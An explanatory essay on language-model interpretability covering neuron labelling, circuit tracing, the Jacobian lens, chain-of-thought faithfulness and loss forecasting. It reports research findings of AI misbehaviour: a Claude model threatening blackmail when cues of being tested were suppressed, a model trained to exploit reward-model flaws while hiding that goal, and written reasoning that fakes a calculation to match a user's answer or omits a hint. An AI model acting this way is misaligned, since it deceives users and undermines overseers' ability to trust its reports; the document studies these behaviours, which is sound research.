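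The weakness of the 90% figure is that it depends on judging which things are "related", and almost any two things have something in common if a person can look for the link afterwards. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes with the threshold. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those count. When he looked closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons seemed free of arbitrary mixtures. He considers any single score a rough guide and gave one mainly because early readers felt lost without it.

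### From an essay to measurements

The next month, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Kimi K3, this model divides most of its neurons into experts and uses only a few experts for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that rise would lower the typical probability it gives the correct token from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

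AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron that was examined. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages where the neuron fired, meaning became strongly active, from random text with 95% accuracy. New passages written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This second test is more convincing. Even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, but it is little help in writing a passage that activates a neuron more strongly than any of that real text.

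Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's strong activations fall into a small number of groups, which they call modes, and that most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. They also found that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the token's list of numbers when it is active, whereas most earlier studies had looked at the text that makes a neuron active. They published the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, three years after the company's researchers had turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders.

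Some confusing neurons are much easier to understand when we look at which tokens they push the model toward. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the token "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

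The words "at the same time" matter because a neuron could do one job today and an unrelated one tomorrow and still pass this test. That may be good enough for explaining a particular answer, where only the neuron's job in that answer counts. But a fixed list of neurons and their meanings would have to include the other jobs as well.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed the worry that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They found that researchers usually do have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

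The figures in this debate measure such different things that a direct comparison is misleading.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons with an explanation good enough for GPT-4 to guess their activations |
| About 90% | Cammarata | Neuron poles that have one main job, by an audit's judgment |
| 95% | Tigges and colleagues | Accuracy at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text |
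| 1% or less | Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects better tools, a newer model and a more lenient question, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributed. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2, or applying the 2023 score to Qwen3-32B, would do much to separate their effects.

### How many neurons a model needs

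The Goodfire deletion test covered one model. At the end of November, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a version of it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, described in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite and about six in Qwen3.

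Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take more than three days at one per second without stopping. Arora and colleagues needed just 200 neurons because they studied only the choice between two verbs. Both results can be right, since a model processing ordinary text uses its knowledge of grammar, facts and style all at once.

The same group also recalculated the Goodfire figure. The 320 neurons are 7.8% of the 4,096 in the chosen experts, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has an expert that is always on, which the Goodfire team left untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough, which is more than 7.8% but still a small share.

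None of this tests whether the neurons are readable. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token and each one could still have a clear meaning. inneratom-ai say they have not yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim and plan to do a labeling study next.

### The replies from other researchers

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. MIT Technology Review also asked skeptics, and *Media Monitor* reports their replies. Potts said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata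 acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The word "hunch" is now out of date, since the article appeared in October and Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their measurements in November. Nanda's reply has held up better. In 2024 researchers could already name millions of features with a sparse autoencoder. If the neurons themselves have names, researchers don't need this second network or have to worry about its reconstruction error, but they still have a very long list of names.

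Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, shows that neurons work well for tools that need no training of their own. Neurons selected to detect harmful text in open models generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Classifiers of this kind had also beaten sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

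The blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the Goodfire results came from. People want to look inside models mainly to predict what the models will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be very useful. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of real text are a step in this direction, but they test a description of one neuron, not a prediction of what the model will do.

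The field's history is another reason for caution. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the field's findings have repeatedly caused excitement and that none has lasted. The dispute over superposition fits that pattern whichever side is right, because either researchers misread the standard evidence for several years or the new reading is wrong. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes tests by outsiders such as inneratom-ai more valuable.

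### From a name to a job

The neuron that adds "John" already had an automatic description, written in the usual way from the texts that activate it. The description may have been accurate about those texts, but it did not mention John, the one thing the neuron contributes to the answer.

The nine-parameter network shows why this can happen. The activation h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and that description is complete and correct. The network outputs h1 − 2·h2, so h2 cancels the 2 that h1 contributes. If we changed the −2 to +2, h2 would respond to the same inputs and deserve the same name, but the network would output 4 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1. To know what h2 is for, we have to look at the weights that come after it.

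In a language model, thousands of neurons in later layers may use what one neuron adds, and each combines it with other inputs. Sparse autoencoders make these effects harder to trace, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains. A feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, such as the max(0, …) in the small network. Even with two well-labeled features, one in an early layer and one in a later layer, a researcher still has to work through all those neurons to find out how the early one affects the late one. Reading the neurons directly avoids this particular obstacle, and Arora and colleagues used this approach to trace neurons that map a city to its state.

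Even a correct label can suggest the wrong idea of the method a model uses. Llama does represent the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't move around that circle to count forward from August.

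## How particular answers are computed

To explain a particular answer, a researcher has to follow how one feature influences the next, from the words of the prompt to the token the model picks. Anthropic published a method for this, called circuit tracing, in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

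### A readable copy of the model

At the time, Anthropic's researchers thought that neurons often mixed too many concepts to be interpretable, so their method begins by replacing the neurons with a second network, called a transcoder. The transcoder receives the same input as the neurons and learns to produce the same output using a few active features from a large dictionary. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it replaces the neurons' computation, so researchers can see how one feature affects another.

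The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token. On a standard measure of error, its output differed from the real neurons' output by 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5%.

Replacing all the neurons with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the 18-layer model with its replacement on prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%, which excluded trivial cases. The two models' top predictions matched on about 50% of these prompts.

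That is too unreliable for explaining single answers, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real neurons' output at every step and add it back as an error term. They also copy the attention shares from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the original output because these corrections force it to, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate.

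With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from three places. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "state" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.6, and an error term contributes 0.4. The total is 3, so two thirds of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas". The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow in a graph that runs from the prompt to the output.

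The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes that matter least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces what the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In one graph, for example, they combined three features for the word "digital" in different contexts into a single box because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for that prompt.

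The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as predicted.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It might first identify Texas as the state and then Austin as its capital, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

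In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed a group of features that pushes the model to name a capital city. Both routes lead to features that push the model toward "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that pushes toward capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and found the features for California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

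If the model had only memorized the ending, changing the intermediate state should not have produced the matching capital. But the graph also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. The researchers also found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just before the model produces it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know exactly what the features do.

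### The sum 36 + 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the answer. Its features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" feed a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles only the last digits. Its feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

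The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table, because it works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The network needs this intermediate step for the same reason that one neuron could not compute "exclusive or". If a single feature read the two numbers directly and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5.

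Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 changed the answer to 98. It stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the last digit of 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report this mismatch and warn against reading too much into matches like the first.

They consider their result broadly consistent with the wave-like addition that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, and even closer to the rival account that a model adds by combining many rules of thumb.

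### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They chose their published examples from among these successes, and say that even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, so at three hours per graph, a 300-token answer would take 900 hours.

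With the attention shares fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which is a large gap. In one test, the model had to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it correctly picked B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks text following the letter B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

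The error terms are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that push it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names switch these off. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

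Finally, the copy may compute the same output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. Some of the tests used to confirm the graph are also weaker than they look, because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

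### Circuits made of neurons

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library that draws these graphs for popular open models. Arora and colleagues traced the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. This avoids the reconstruction error, but their method still holds the attention shares fixed when it calculates influence.

Researchers repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Software identified 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer, and the researchers selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. One of the six groups failed the test, because changing the neurons for the word "state" did not affect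 the model's top answer.

This is good evidence for the step through Texas, because a different team found it in a different company's model using different units. It is weaker evidence for the list of 23 neurons, since people chose those neurons from the 257 partly because their descriptions made sense.

In the grammar test, about 100 neurons were enough to control which verb the model preferred, but a circuit also includes the connections between its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the preference. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up paper, *ADAG*, automates the grouping and the descriptions.

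On a given input, a small part of a language model can be enough to reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found this in a variety of models in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, by looking for the part of each network that best reproduces the full output. That part came mostly from the early layers.

### Words the model is close to producing

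In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a method for reading intermediate steps without drawing a graph. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in a token's list of numbers changes the score of every word in the vocabulary, both for the next token and for later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The lens can then turn the activations from a new prompt into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

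One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, "8", but it appeared on the lens's list partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model answered "6". In another test, they replaced the France pattern with the China pattern while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), this single edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The Dallas experiment did not test whether one edit could change several kinds of answer.

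These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The lens therefore shows a part of the model that matters for such reasoning, but little of the rest. It also misses many concepts that take more than one token to write, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

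The lens can reveal a reason for an answer that the answer does not mention. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model did not threaten blackmail, and the lens's list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers suppressed the patterns related to being in a test, the model threatened blackmail some of the time, so its good behavior apparently depended in part on signs that the scenario was staged.

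### Several explanations for the same behavior

More than one graph may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on "exclusive or", the function that our nine-parameter network computes. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could try every possible circuit. For each circuit, they deleted everything outside it and checked whether it still gave the right outputs. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

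They then looked for a meaning for each neuron in these circuits, allowing only simple logical operations such as "and" and "or". "Exclusive or" has several correct descriptions, including "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions give the same result for every input but use different intermediate steps. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations.

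Swapping activations, as in the Texas and California test, also did not show which method the network used. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate methods and, for each, looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect that the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, in 159 arrangements in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The number fell when they trained one network on several functions at once, which is closer to how a language model learns.

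These networks are far simpler than a language model, and "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where two rival explanations could differ. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

Later work has found related problems. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the overlap between two circuits in a transformer depends on where the researcher stops pruning and which circuit they report. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives evidence that pruning can produce neat circuits that were not present in the original model.

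How much this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without being the only correct one. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, many circuits for the Dallas prompt could include a step through Texas but differ in which features carry it. So I would trust the claim that the model takes this step much more than any particular list of features.

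### Asking the model

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be inaccurate, so it can't replace tracing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. When the researchers traced the answer to this version of the question, they found the same kinds of features as before, including the rough estimate that the explanation left out.

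According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the updates to its parameters. When asked how it added two numbers, Claude therefore gives a plausible description of how people add.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could be more reliable than an explanation given afterward, because the model uses it as input when it produces the answer. But the text can still misrepresent how the model arrived at its steps.

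In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The correct cosine is about 0.755. The graph showed that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, Claude got 8 whatever the user suggested.

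### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning without tracing its computation, which lets them test many more questions. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, so they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

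In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In March 2026, *Lie to Me* (Young) extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than number of parameters did.

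| Test | What the figure covers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Lowest of 12 open models | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | Highest of 12 open models | 89.9% |
| Young, 2026 | Hints that appeal to the user's opinion, all 12 models | 53.9% |

Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as models suppressing what they recognize, but final answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out much else.

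The figures depend on who or what judges the text. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to explain this way.

Even a rate of 100% would not show that the reasoning describes the whole computation, because the test checks for only one influence that the researchers planted. A model could mention the hint every time and still describe its arithmetic incorrectly. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people spot dangerous behavior even when it doesn't mirror the internal computation.

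### Reports of internal states

A model can report some of its internal activity correctly. Anthropic asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was at the top of the Jacobian lens's list, and Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they told Claude that they might have inserted a thought. They inserted the pattern for "lightning", and Claude reported that the thought was about lightning. They got the same result with many other concepts.

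The lens finds patterns by their effect on the words the model produces, so inserting the "rugby" pattern should make "rugby" more likely. The switch from France to China is stronger evidence that the model uses these patterns for more than naming things, because the answers included "Beijing" and "yuan", not just "China".

Anthropic found that Claude was less able to report on patterns outside this small set. One guess is that the features that do the addition lie outside the set, which could explain Claude's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. Either way, a correct report about a sport is no reason to trust the same model's report about its arithmetic.

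### From one answer to the whole model

The evidence indicates that Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt depended partly on an internal step that stands for Texas. Changing that step changed the answer in the expected way. The evidence doesn't show that the listed features are the complete cause or the only valid description, or that the model answers every question about capitals this way.

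Researchers have to test more than one prompt to make a claim about a kind of answer. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals and adjusted a single neuron that pushes Llama toward capitals. For most of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. One cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

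Other features do not generalize so well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Two answers can be the same word and still involve different features, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

A few traced answers don't explain the whole model. Anthropic's announcement of the two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers can sometimes support a claim about a behavior that appears across many conversations, but this is much easier when they know what to look for.

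Lindsey et al. studied a model that their colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model had also learned to keep this goal secret. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 prompts written as a conversation, but only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

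Even in this model, the hidden goal did not fully explain every odd answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", another preference it had learned in training. Ordinary recipe features contributed most to that answer, which suggests that training had also built the preference directly into how the model handles recipes.

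## What can be predicted without knowing the mechanism

People often predict things without knowing the mechanism. A driver who has never looked under the hood can be fairly sure that the car will start tomorrow. How far this works for AI depends on what you want to predict. Amodei writes that, because nobody understands AI models, "we cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behavior that developers never intended. The common shorter version, that nobody knows how AI works and so nobody can predict or trust it, is broader.

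### Forecasting the average error

Developers are best at predicting the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the computing power, the training data or the number of parameters. The podcast CoRecursive uses this result to explain why adding more hardware worked so well. For computing power, the curve is:

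loss = a · C^(−0.05)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and a is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller runs. With a = 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If a small model has a loss of 3, a model trained with ten times the computing power should reach 2.67, and one with a hundred times, 2.38. The typical probability that the model gives the correct token, e^(−loss), would rise from 5.0% to 6.9% and then to 9.2%. A company can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

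A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements, and it doesn't describe how the model works. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a 2020 paper on scaling laws had recommended too little training text for the size of the model. A scaling law also assumes that developers keep using the same recipe at a larger scale. A better recipe shifts the whole curve, and the formula can't predict when someone will find one.

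The loss is an average over every token, so it is a poor measure of any particular ability. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one sum, and the answer is a single token. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%, the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average falls by only 0.0046. The average would fall by the same amount if the model still couldn't add but gave every token a probability 1.0046 times as high as before.

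Tasks with many steps are even harder to forecast, because a gradual improvement in accuracy on each step can look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses, but on November 22 Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use the loss in shared safety limits. He describes training as a simpler and "less interpretable" process than the methods that developers build around it.

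METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token was growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%.

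The 2020 formula would not have predicted this. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. With an exponent of 0.05, reducing the loss by 0.156 would take about 50 times the computing power. The comparison is rough because the exponent came from ordinary text, while OpenAI measured the loss on code.

One fairly mundane explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI may have applied two years of improvements and extra hardware all at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for about that long. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations have to be better than this one. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

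### Similar losses, different abilities

On December 4 Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his reply, lists the losses of several OpenAI models next to their scores on a capability index:

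| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but only the third-highest index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

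In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much models improve when their loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal losses, the capability index rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. It isn't clear whether the same is true of the leading companies' closed models.

The acceleration in OpenAI's loss did not carry over to abilities either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a series of output tokens, which a measure of single tokens would miss. They call this a hypothesis and say they checked it less thoroughly than their usual reports.

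Over longer periods, a lower loss has gone along with better performance in practice. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls it fascinating how well loss and performance still match, given that the loss doesn't measure success at any task. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect the next model with a much lower loss to be better in general, but the scaling law can't predict what it will be better at, because it has no term for any ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, a claim that is difficult to check.

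### Why training works on new examples

A theory of training could support better predictions than a fitted curve. It would have to explain why a network generalizes, meaning that it does well on examples it has never seen.

The earlier network with only two training examples could learn to return its input or to square it. It could also learn x + 5·sin(2πx), which is also correct for 0 and 1 but gives 5.25 for an input of 0.25. All three functions have a training loss of zero, so the loss doesn't show which one the network learned.

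Since the late 1960s, mathematicians have been able to guarantee good results on new data when the set of functions a system can represent is small enough. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from around 2022, explains why this doesn't help with large networks. The guarantee covers the worst case, so one bad function among a million good ones can break it, and a large network can represent many bad functions, including ones that memorize examples with random labels. In practice, training rarely ends at a bad function. Gradient descent tends to find smooth functions, and extra parameters can make it easier to fit all the data smoothly.

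According to the post, researchers at the time knew many properties that correlate with generalization and some of the ways gradient descent favors better functions. They had not found any property that causes generalization, since every candidate failed under some experimental condition. Given a network and its training loss, they couldn't predict how well it would do on new data, or even which of two networks would do better.

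In 2026 Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which names the emerging theory "learning mechanics". The AI company Imbue, which funds Simon's research, interviewed them about it. They give five reasons for optimism:

- Some simplified networks can be solved exactly with mathematics.
- Extreme cases, such as an infinitely wide network, reveal behavior that real networks share.
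- Simple equations describe overall quantities, as the scaling law does for the loss.
- Researchers can disentangle the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the step size.
- Networks with different designs and tasks show some of the same phenomena.

The work on hyperparameters has already been useful. Developers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the best step size, and the best value for a small model usually doesn't work for a large one. They can use a method called μTransfer to convert it. With one common update rule, the step size for most of the weights should shrink in proportion to the network's width, so if 0.001 works best for a network 1,000 numbers wide, one that is 10,000 wide should use 0.0001. Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one, which works only if engineers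 know how the strength of materials changes with size.

Simon likens interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and says that learning mechanics is further from the meaning of what a model computes. A complete theory of learning mechanics might predict a huge model's loss very accurately without predicting whether the model will flatter its users. He, Wang and colleagues connected training to the method a network learns by proving which frequencies come to dominate in an addition network, but nobody has a comparable proof for a chatbot.

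### What testing can establish

Developers mostly find out what a model can do by testing it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode, explains METR's statement that Claude Opus 4.5 had a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

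A company can use this to estimate how hard a programming task it can give the model before failure becomes more likely than success, but not to predict which tasks will fail. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours may still fail some ten-minute tasks. METR is also finding it difficult to keep up, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

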